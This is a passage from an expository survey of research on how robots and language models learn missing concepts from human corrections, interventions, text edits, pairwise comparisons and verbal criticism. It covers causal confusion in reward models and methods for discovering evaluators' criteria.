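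Bobu and colleagues (2018) said that a robot should ideally detect that a feature is missing and also identify it. They thought one correction would rarely provide enough data to identify it, given how many features could be missing. When their later system cannot explain a push, it prompts the person for feature traces, which are separate lessons about the missing feature.

### Which change did the person care about?

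A push narrows the search for the missing feature, but it usually changes several things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the push.

One test used a laptop that the arm had to avoid and, right next to it, a cup that it could safely ignore. The arm learned from feature traces in which it moved away from the laptop. All four models tested learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had been standing, rather than the laptop itself.

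Then the researchers kept the arm's motion fixed and moved only the laptop, so nothing else could explain the difference. One model now learned a feature close to the right one. Two others learned to avoid an area that was much too large. The fourth, an older method that receives less information about the objects, did not connect the feature with the laptop.

People can also move objects to express wishes that they can't express by pushing the arm. For example, someone may want a glass on the table to be further from the laptop, but moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them.

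This supports part of the case for corrections, since the right kind of correction can identify what a push leaves ambiguous. But the successful model already received each object's type and the arm's position relative to it, so it started with much of what it needed to build the concept. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied whether people at home would think of moving the laptop to teach the arm.

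### What taking over and staying silent reveal

When someone takes control of a robot, they reveal when they lost patience with it, and what they do next works like a short demonstration. If they only press the stop button, they reveal the timing but don't demonstrate anything. In both cases, the periods when they didn't intervene may also be informative.

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use both an expert's interventions and their absence to constrain how highly the learner may value a situation or an action. In a driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

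Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of why people intervene. They assume that a person compares what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do. They have to rely on a prediction, because by the time the robot has acted it may be too late. The probability that they take over is

P(take over) = N(Q(own action) − average Q(expected robot action) − c)

Q is the total future reward that follows from an action, judged by what the person really wants. The number c is the penalty for stepping in. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero.

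Suppose c is 2. If the person's action is better than the robot's by 4, they take over with probability N(2), or about 0.98. If it is better by only 1, the probability is N(−1), or about 0.16. If an observer thinks these two cases are equally likely and then sees the person do nothing, the probability that the robot was making only the small mistake rises from 50% to about 97%.

The same silence is much weaker evidence if stepping in is hard. If the controller is across the room and c is 6, the person will probably do nothing in either case, and the observer's estimate rises only to about 51%.

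A person's decision not to intervene could help reveal missing concepts, because people judge the robot by everything they care about, including things it can't measure. If someone lets the arm carry a cup past them without stepping in, the cup's distance from them was probably acceptable, even if the arm doesn't take that distance into account. After a few dozen runs, the arm would have a set of situations that people accepted and a smaller set that they didn't, and it could look for something that distinguishes the two.

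Many things might distinguish the situations where a person intervenes from those where they don't, and the person doesn't explain why they did or didn't take over. If people always sit on the same side of the table, "near the person" and "near that edge of the table" produce the same pattern of interventions. Moving the chairs would help, as it does with demonstrations.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method on a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm's initial policy, or way of choosing actions, could not do the task. In each round of training, a person supervised three runs and took over when they wanted to. After four rounds, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods barely improved.

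In a study of 10 people, participants intervened roughly 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier ones, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. This suggests that the model's formula captures part of how people decide whether to intervene.

The block task does not show that interventions revealed a missing concept. The arm needed to learn a precise movement, which it could do by copying what the person did near the hole. It had no list of features that it could add to. An arm trained this way might learn to carry the cup around a person in their usual seat but fail when the person moves.

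People also intervene for reasons unrelated to missing concepts. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that people tend to take over when a robot is struggling to get into a difficult part of a task, and hand back control once it is through. Such an intervention shows where the robot lacks skill, such as in getting a block into a hole, even though it may already represent everything the person cares about.

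The timing of an intervention is also imprecise. Korkmaz and Bıyık say that a person may wait until the robot fails in a way that is easy to fix. Their model does not capture this because it considers only the current situation. They also assume that people predict the robot's behaviour correctly. Someone who wrongly expects the arm to swing towards them may stop it when it was about to turn away.

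### The seconds before a correction

If people step in because things are getting worse, the moments before a correction should contain useful evidence. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

They turned each correction into a series of comparisons. After the person stepped in, they assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned. For the period before, they tried assuming either that each moment was worse than the last or that the robot's behaviour improved up to a peak and then got worse. They trained models to assign situations values consistent with these comparisons.

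The researchers then used the values for two tasks: inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and forecasting how soon they would step in. People's actions after stepping in were especially useful for inferring the goal. The assumption of steady decline worked best for forecasting. In the runs used to choose settings, forecasts based on it were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for a model trained on moment-by-moment comparisons from after the correction.

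A model that combined both periods did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before a correction, five of the six models made worse forecasts. The build-up to a correction therefore seems to matter, as well as the situation at the moment the person steps in.

An arm that is missing a concept could therefore find candidates by searching for a quantity that was getting steadily worse before the person stepped in and better afterwards. In the kitchen, the distance between the cup and the person would fit. The distance to the edge of the table might fit too, but fewer quantities will show both the worsening and the improvement than either one alone.

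Wang and Fitzgerald did not try this. Their robot had a fixed set of features, such as progress towards the goal, and the training used the true goal of each task. But one of their results is relevant. When the value was a weighted sum of the features, the models inferred the goal poorly. With a small neural network that could combine the same features in more complicated ways, the best model's error fell from 1.57 to 0.07, where zero is perfect. Some gaps in a weighted sum may therefore come from how the agent combines its measurements, in which case it doesn't need new ones.

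### Edits to text

When someone edits a language model's draft, the changed words show exactly where they were dissatisfied. Accidental changes should also be rarer than with pushes, since there is no heavy arm to steer. But edits are ambiguous in the same way as pushes. Suppose a model writes "You failed to send the figures" and the user changes it to "We haven't received the figures yet". The user may want to sound more polite, avoid blaming a client, or allow that the email may have been lost. The model can treat the edit as a demonstration, a preference or a cost, as Misra and colleagues describe, but none of these records the user's reason.

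The test for wasted effort could in principle work here as well. Suppose a system scores drafts only on length and grammar, and a user rewrites a dozen words without changing either score. Leaving the draft alone would have produced the same scores with less effort, so the user must have cared about something else. As with a push, the edit would show that a criterion is missing but not what it is.

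A language model can go further than the arm because it can compare the two versions and describe the difference in words. It might infer that the user wants a less accusing tone and follow that rule in later emails. If the inference is right, the edit has helped identify what the user wants. But a model that can describe an accusing tone and avoid it on request probably had the concept already and wasn't applying it, so the edit does not show that the concept was missing. To show that an edit exposed a missing concept, researchers would need to find a criterion that the model could not follow even after someone explained it.

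Unedited text is also hard to interpret. A user who leaves a paragraph alone may be happy with it, may not have read it, or may have decided it wasn't worth fixing. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's terms, c, the effort of intervening, is low for changing one word and high for reorganising a report, so a lack of edits is stronger evidence that the user accepts the wording than that they accept the structure.

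## The view that enough comparisons will expose any missing concept

A push or an edit takes effort, so people may let small faults pass. To compare two runs of a robot arm, they only have to pick one. They don't need to know how to steer the arm or describe what went wrong, and they can judge behaviour that nobody would demonstrate, such as almost spilling the coffee. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that preference labels cost less than expert demonstrations or language input. People may also work out some of their criteria only while judging examples.

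In the earlier kitchen example, the arm learned nothing from twenty identical picks because its three features had the same values for both routes. Supporters of comparisons can reply that the arm didn't need a fixed list of features. A neural network can take the raw positions of the cup, the laptop and the person as input and assign each run a reward directly. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the noisily rational model, with β set to 1.

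If the person keeps picking routes that stay away from their chest, the network can make those picks more probable by computing something like the distance between cup and person. Nobody has to name that distance or know that it was missing. On this view, anything that affects people's choices will eventually show up, given enough varied pairs. (When the features are right, there is also a proof that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights the most.)

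### Choices that no weighting can explain

Comparisons can also reveal a gap in a fixed list of features. In another made-up example, the person sits to the left of the laptop. The arm shows them a short route past the laptop's left side and a longer one past its right side, and they pick the longer one. Then they move to the right, see the same two routes, and pick the shorter one. Let d be the longer route's feature totals minus the shorter route's. The first pick requires w·d > 0 and the second w·d < 0. No weights w satisfy both, so something outside the list must have affected at least one pick.

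*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this test to 80 people who evaluated chatbot answers. Each choice a person makes rules out some ways of weighting their own ratings on separate criteria. If a handful of choices together rule out every weighting, no weighted sum of those criteria can explain the person's preferences.

A contradiction may be a slip. The person may also combine the criteria in some other way, for example by ignoring style unless the facts are right. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) allows for other ways of combining criteria by fitting any function in which a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It uses evaluators' scores rather than comparisons. On real evaluations, much of the variation could not be explained by any function of the criteria, which suggests that evaluators were either inconsistent or using criteria not on the list.

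To find the missing concept, someone has to look at the choices the model predicts badly and identify what the preferred options have in common. In the kitchen example, the preferred routes all avoid wherever the person is sitting. This pattern is easy to see in two pairs but not in 30,000, so researchers who study language models have automated the search.

### Finding criteria in preference data

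In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets of choices between answers, without starting from a list of criteria. Chatbots wrote most of the answers. The researchers used an existing model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a new list that represents how the two differ, but a person can't interpret those numbers.

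A sparse autoencoder makes the description more readable. It is a small neural network trained to compress the 1,536 numbers into 32 and reconstruct the originals from them. On average, only four of the 32 can be non-zero per pair. The network therefore does best when each number represents a common difference, such as only one answer using emojis. The number's sign shows which answer has more of the feature.

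Movva and colleagues then gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong and asked it to describe the difference. To check the description, they had another model use it to label 300 other pairs, and kept it only if the labels correlated significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

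On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, often against answers with unsafe content. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests did not get significantly worse.

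The features also matched many of the reasons people gave. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices, but the method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This difference suggests that choices alone contain information about people's reasons.

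A dataset can only reveal preferences about things that differ within its pairs. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In PRISM, 21 different models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. If the agent passes the person at the same distance in both runs of every pair, no number of comparisons will show that this distance matters.

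In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same method to language models that act as judges, using three models' choices on 27,734 pairs. The sparse autoencoder produced 18 features with reliable descriptions, which predicted the choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to predict the choices produced 32 features that scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had reliable descriptions. A model can therefore learn much more from comparisons than people can easily identify in it.

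### Starting from the model's mistakes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, search for new criteria where the existing ones fail. They used about 36,600 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model first proposes criteria that distinguish the winner of a pair from the loser. The system then learns how much each criterion counts and scores each pair with

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

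Here zᵢ is a language model's estimate of how much better the winner does on criterion i. The weight wᵢ is the same for all prompts, while αᵢ measures how relevant the criterion is to the current prompt. A positive F means the criteria predict the right winner.

If F is negative or barely positive, the system treats the pair as unexplained by its criteria. A language model writes another answer to the same prompt that looks good but is worse than the winner in some important way. It then proposes criteria that separate the winner from both inferior answers. The system drops criteria that add little, and runs three rounds of this process in total.

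Sun and colleagues tested the result on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. A language model chose the right answer 59.0% of the time with criteria it had written itself, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with criteria that people wrote for each prompt. On safety questions, however, it scored 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse. This is a problem for the view, because a concern that rarely decides a comparison produces few errors to learn from, even if it matters a lot.

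In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria while a model is training. They began with human-written checklists for 3,364 prompts. For each prompt in a training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the checklist doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.

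They also proved that the error an incomplete checklist causes in each training update is at most the sum of the missing criteria's absolute weights, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Omitting one heavily weighted criterion can therefore do as much damage as omitting many lightly weighted ones.

On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the trained model's win rate was 46.4% with the original checklists, 48.1% when the language model added criteria after looking at single answers, and 55.0% when it added them after looking at pairs. Pairs had a much smaller advantage on held-out prompts with human-written checklists, scoring 63.2 against 62.9 for single answers on general questions and 41.5 against 40.9 on expert ones. The results suggest that comparing answers helps a language model think of criteria. But no person chose between the answers, so the study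 does not show that human choices would have revealed the same gaps.

Two answers may differ in a way that doesn't matter to people. *PReMISE* (2026) therefore keeps a criterion only if the winning answers score higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. It gives the example of length, which may distinguish many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half of them. This check removes criteria unrelated to people's choices, but not criteria that only correlate with what people care about.

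### When something else fits the labels

In many preference datasets, longer answers win more often, so a model can predict the winner partly by counting words, using length as a stand-in for quality. In the kitchen, the side of the table where the person always sits can stand in for the person, as it could with interventions. A flexible model can learn either the stand-in or what it stands for, and the comparisons don't establish which is right. Researchers call this problem causal confusion.

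In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of these problems. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, using the task's known true reward to label each pair. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

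| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two measures are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

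More comparisons helped only in some cases. As the number of pairs grew from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%. In a simulated running task, the reward model misidentified the reward with 780 pairs but got it roughly right with 7,140. Tien and colleagues think this task was easier because its reward depended mainly on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

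Another experiment tested a missing concept directly by preventing the reward model for feeding from observing what happened to the food, although the labels still depended on it. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The model gave too much weight to what it could observe, including joint angles irrelevant to the true reward, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could have learned the task, but the comparisons had produced a misleading reward model.

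The scratching task tested whether a network can build a concept from raw measurements. The reward model had all the positions and forces it needed to recognise a scratch, but it failed to learn the concept even with more data, a larger network and perfect labels. It performed much better when given an additional input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

Those experiments used small networks and simulated labels, but later work has found the same kind of problem elsewhere. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a robot that sees a large red box and a small blue one in every comparison. The person always prefers the large box, but the robot may learn to prefer red. In simulations in *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), features learned from preferences were often less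 useful than random ones.

Language models also pick up accidental differences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies training data in which one model writes every better answer and another writes every worse one. The trained models' accuracy at picking the intended winner differed by about 27% from that of models trained on more varied pairs, and the high accuracy did not lead to better behaviour. According to the paper, this happens because the two writing models differ in systematic ways unrelated to quality, and the trained model learns those differences too.

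Movva and colleagues found that answers in the Community Alignment dataset were 34 percentage points less likely to win if they mentioned environmental sustainability, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, people had asked about formal clothes or building a website, so sustainability was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise sustainability instead of irrelevance, even when someone asks about sustainability.

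### Choosing better pairs

A supporter of comparisons can reply that these experiments used the wrong pairs. A large blue box next to a small red one would show whether the person cares about size or colour, just as moving the chair helps in the kitchen.

Moya and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method called tie training, which *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes. They add pairs that are equal on the real criterion but differ on the stand-in, and label the winners at random. For example, two answers may contain the same facts in different styles. Suppose the stand-in differs by 1 in such a pair and has a weight of 2 in the learned reward. The model then gives a probability of 0.88 to half of the random labels and 0.12 to the other half. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, is 1.13. With a weight of zero, the model gives every label a probability of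 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the weight towards zero.

Collecting more of the usual pairs would not have this effect. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues traced reliance on a stand-in to two properties of the whole population of pairs: winners may have more of the stand-in on average, and the stand-in may correlate with the real criterion. A larger sample from the same population has the same two properties. This is a serious objection to the claim that enough comparisons will expose any missing concept, but it doesn't rule out that the right comparisons will.

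Removing a stand-in can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses two methods that made rewards depend less on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting for one stand-in can push a model towards others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models have overcorrected and now penalise long answers.

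Seeing where a pattern occurs helps in deciding whether it is a stand-in. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups preference data by topic and estimates which features the labels reward in each group. It keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. In the sustainability example, this method could show whether people reject the subject everywhere or only in answers about clothes and websites.

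Tie training has a more basic limitation for an agent that is missing a concept. To make a tie, someone must know the real criterion well enough to hold it constant. An arm that can't compute the cup's distance from a person can't choose two routes that are equal in that respect. Its owner could still vary the scene without knowing what is missing, as with demonstrations. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) similarly recommends choosing pairs that cover the differences that will matter when the model is in use, but it leaves open how to collect them in practice.

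A short reason given with a choice can also help. Hwang and colleagues' method uses a sentence such as "because it picks up the large box" to split the robot's representation of each run into a part aligned with the sentence's embedding and a part that is not. It trains the first part to explain the choice. When the researchers made changes such as swapping the colours of the boxes, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

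### Testing the reward on new behaviour

Tien and colleagues' reward models were accurate on held-out pairs but led to poor behaviour when a robot acted on them. That accuracy only showed that the rewards worked on runs similar to those in training. In their tests with noisy labels, a model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

A better test is to let the robot optimise the learned reward, then show people what it does. In the feeding task, the reward model would score the run in which the spoon goes behind the person's head higher, but the person would pick the ordinary run. Adding this pair to the training data would count against the signed difference. Rezaei and colleagues do something similar by repeatedly comparing the current model's answers with those of an earlier version.

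Tien and colleagues recommend more varied data and repeated rounds of questions, but they describe reward learning with unobservable causes as an open problem. If the spoon stays in front of the face but the food falls off, people will reject the run. The reward model will learn that the run was bad, but if its inputs don't include the food, it may associate the rejection with the angle of a joint.

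Researchers can also plant a stand-in. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a flattering opening to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones, then tests whether the reward model has learned to favour flattery. The paper's method greatly reduced this effect. But planting a stand-in only tests for a weakness researchers have already thought of.

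### A good fit can hide the gap

The two main arguments for comparisons are in tension. A model with a fixed list of features makes errors that reveal a missing concept. A more flexible model may avoid those errors by learning a stand-in for the concept, which can hide the gap, as with demonstrations.

An engineer could detect a missing concept by comparing the two kinds of model. If a network predicts new choices much better than the best weighting of the known features, it is using something that the features or their weighted sum leave out. In Movva and colleagues' results, the gap was small on LMArena, where their readable features scored 0.700 at predicting choices and a trained reward model scored 0.716. The gap was much larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, where the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the readable features missed much of what predicted people's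 choices there. This test would also pick up stand-ins, and it can't find a concept that never differs within a pair.

Comparisons can help to *identify* the missing concept only if a person or another model interprets them, and the search is limited to what that interpreter can express. *UNMASK* (2026) found length and formatting patterns in a set of preference data without specifying them in advance. In one part of the data, however, none of its 95 candidate patterns passed the tests. This could mean either that there was no pattern or that the method had no way to describe it.

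Comparisons are easier to interpret when judges also say what influenced them. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), four language models compared 2,000 pairs of essays from each of two collections and cited features of the writing. Grouping these citations gave between 6 and 16 reliable features for each judge in each collection. Essays' total scores on these features correlated with human grades at 0.89 to 0.92 in one collection and 0.77 to 0.86 in the other.

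A network can sometimes *learn* a missing concept from comparisons alone, if its inputs contain the necessary information and the comparisons rule out other features that could explain the same choices. For the kitchen arm, that means including the person's location in the inputs, training on comparisons from many seating positions, and then testing the learned reward with the chair somewhere new.

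## The view that criticism in words is the most direct

The person could tell the robot arm, "Keep it away from me," instead of judging pairs of runs from different seats around the table. A choice or a push is only indirect evidence of what the person cares about. With this remark, the person asks for more distance from themselves, so anyone who understands it knows that the arm is missing the concept of distance from the person.

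Words can also carry more information than other feedback. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, point out that a comparison provides at most one bit, because it only shows which of two runs the person preferred. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, make a similar complaint about numerical rewards. A learner that gets only a score has to work out what the task is by trial and error, as well as how to do it. A person who can talk to the learner can explain a mistake or suggest a fix, without any special equipment. (A theorem also shows that richer language feedback can make learning exponentially faster.)

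But software has to translate the remark into a change in the arm's behaviour, and it loses the concept if it matches every remark to a fixed list of features. It also matters who or what wrote the criticism in a study, because a model's criticism can only include concepts the model has.

### Matching remarks to a fixed list

In an early study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) looked at how people teach when they can say anything they like. They designed a game in which one player, the learner, has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Some shapes earn points and others lose them, but only a second player, the teacher, can see which. After each round, the teacher sends the learner messages.

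In games played by 104 pairs of human teachers and learners, 63% of rounds included a judgement of what the learner had done, 34% a description of which objects were good or bad, and 6% advice about a better move. Teachers tended to describe the objects at first and switch to praise as the learner improved. Teachers therefore named features mostly when the learner was doing badly, which is when a missing concept is likely to matter.

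Sumers and colleagues then wrote programs to take the learner's place. For each remark, a program estimates ζ (zeta), a number for how positive the remark is, and f, a list of the features it is about. The program assumes that

ζ = w·f + noise

so every remark is evidence about the reward weights w. How the program fills in f depends on the kind of remark.

| Remark | What it is about | Features in f |
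|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | What the learner just did | Those of the objects it collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | What it could have done | Those of the objects in that corner |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | The rewards themselves | Light-blue squares |

The program starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 for each weight, and a noise variance of 0.5. The remark about light-blue squares has a ζ of 13, which raises their weight to 13 × 25 / 25.5, or about 12.7. Praise is less precise. If the learner has collected one light-blue square and one yellow circle, and the teacher's praise has a ζ of 17, each kind of object gets half the credit in f. Both weights then rise to about 16.3, even if yellow circles lose points.

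The "literal" learner does only this. The "pragmatic" learner also makes assumptions about how people talk. It treats "pink circles", with no opinion attached, as praise for pink circles, and it lowers the weight of every feature the teacher didn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network that Sumers and colleagues trained to predict the weights from the human conversations.

Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. On average, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the maximum score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, though they had the advantage of seeing their own scores. The pragmatic learner scored higher with descriptions of objects, which name the relevant features, than with judgements of its behaviour. In a separate test on messages from the earlier games, it scored 58.2% with only descriptions and 50.4% with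 only judgements.

People wrote all of this feedback, but the researchers had fixed the vocabulary the learners could use. The literal and pragmatic learners searched the messages for known colour and shape words, and the network could output only nine weights. If a teacher had said "avoid the ones near the wall", none of the learners could have given that preference a weight.

This design could even do harm in the kitchen. An arm with no feature for the person would find no match for "you're too close to me", so it might treat the remark as a judgement of its whole path. Because the remark contains no obviously negative word, the pragmatic learner might count it as praise.

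### Putting words and movements in one space

Hirota and colleagues dropped the word list. Their system represents robot movements and remarks as embeddings in a shared space, where adding a remark's embedding to a movement's embedding should give that of a better movement.

To build this space, they collected pairs of runs, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A, such as "move higher". Let a and b be the embeddings of the two runs and m the embedding of the sentence. Training makes the following probability as high as possible:

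P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·(b − a)))

The probability P is high when the step from a to b points in the same direction as m. For example, suppose m for "move farther from the stove" is (1, 0). If b − a is (2, 0), P is 0.88. If b − a is (0, 2), the runs differ in some other way and P is 0.5.

The arm trains a reward network on preferences inferred from people's remarks. When someone watches run a and makes remark m, the first inference is that they would prefer an imaginary run at a + m to the one they saw. The second is that they would prefer a + m to a + m′, where m′ is any other remark they could have made. For example, if they complain about the stove and don't mention speed, moving away from the stove probably matters more to them than slowing down.

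Ten people tried the system on a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon hanging above a pan on a stove. Each gave 20 typed remarks in one session and 20 comparisons in another. In a survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also took 11.3% less time per answer with it, despite having to type, because they watched one run instead of two. They rated the behaviour the arm learned from their remarks higher as well. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient.

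The arm can also choose which run to show next. The best run is one where the arm can't predict the person's remark but expects the person to be sure of it. For example, suppose the arm doesn't know whether its owner cares more about speed or about the pan. It would learn nothing from a run that both kinds of owner would call too fast, but it would get a full bit of information if one kind would say "slower" and the other "farther from the pan".

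In a study with another ten people, this method raised survey scores by 8.31% compared with showing runs at random, but the difference in how people rated the learned behaviour was not statistically significant. The arm had only 32 runs to choose from, so random choice covered many of the same ones. The method also relies on remarks the arm can predict, so it is not especially likely to show a run that would prompt a remark about a missing concept.

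Users of this system can type any sentence, but how the arm responds depends on the training pairs. For the kitchen study, the researchers wrote training sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon, then used a GPT model to expand the set to 496 sentences. The system would still produce an embedding for "Keep it away from me", but nothing in training would have linked that sentence to the person's position, so the arm might respond as if the person had mentioned the pan.

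Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that their system can handle feedback only about objects it saw in this earlier training. To add the person, someone would have to collect runs in which the arm passes people at different distances, with sentences describing the difference. The sentences would name the concept, but the arm would learn how to measure it from the runs.

### Training language models on people's criticism

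A language model can respond to criticism by rewriting its answer, so it doesn't need a list of allowed remarks. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method that uses this ability. Annotators described, in their own words, the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries. A model used each comment to write five new versions and then judged which one followed the comment best. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the chosen versions.

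Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% when the researchers trained GPT-3 on human-written summaries. But generating 64 summaries and picking the best with a model trained on comparisons worked better than any method that trained GPT-3 on text alone, including the one that used criticism. When the researchers combined criticism and comparisons, evaluators preferred the summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, so the two kinds of feedback seem to contribute different information.

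The chosen rewrites addressed the annotator's main point 57.4% of the time. But when the model rewrote summaries without seeing the comments, it addressed that point 30.8% of the time. In those cases, it could already do what the annotator wanted and needed only a second attempt.

Only the largest models of the time could use criticism well. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the version with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next largest, which had 6.7 billion. By 2026, researchers were getting good results from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

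Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaints and requests that people make in ordinary conversations. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The method shows the same model the question and the complaint together, then calculates how likely each token of the original answer is now. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The training signal for each token is

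A = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers the probability of adding a comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06, A is −2.3, and training makes that comma less likely. An unrelated message, such as an arithmetic problem, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, so the criticism came from people. On AlpacaEval, the win rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but became slightly worse at maths and coding. The method also adapted models to individual tastes. After 200 interactions with a user, played by another model, who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 95% of the time.

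This method doesn't limit feedback to a fixed vocabulary, but the training signal comes from the model itself. If the model can't interpret a complaint, reading it won't shift the model's probabilities in a useful direction. The researchers similarly conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret and use people's follow-up messages. Training mostly gets the model to do unprompted what it can already do when asked.

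A model may still be able to build a new concept from familiar ones if the user explains it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to produce answers that match given feedback, without first converting the feedback into a score. The idea comes from image generators, which learn from mixed captions and can then draw combinations that no caption contained.

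### When a model writes the criticism

Many recent studies replace the human critic with a model. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a large model, Qwen3-235B, criticised the answers of a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, which then tried again. Users want a good answer the first time, so the researchers tested two ways to improve the small model's first answers. One trains it to give the revised answer straight away, and the other trains it to predict the criticism.

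On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the small model's first answers were right 37.3% of the time after training with rewards alone. Its accuracy rose to 80.2% when it learned from its improved answers and to 88.0% when it learned to predict the criticism. The gains on a set of maths problems were smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8% and 56.7% respectively. When the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from improved answers worked less well.

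Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much the detail in feedback matters. After reinforcement learning, their model still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. They gave it one of three kinds of feedback on its failed solutions and had it try again.

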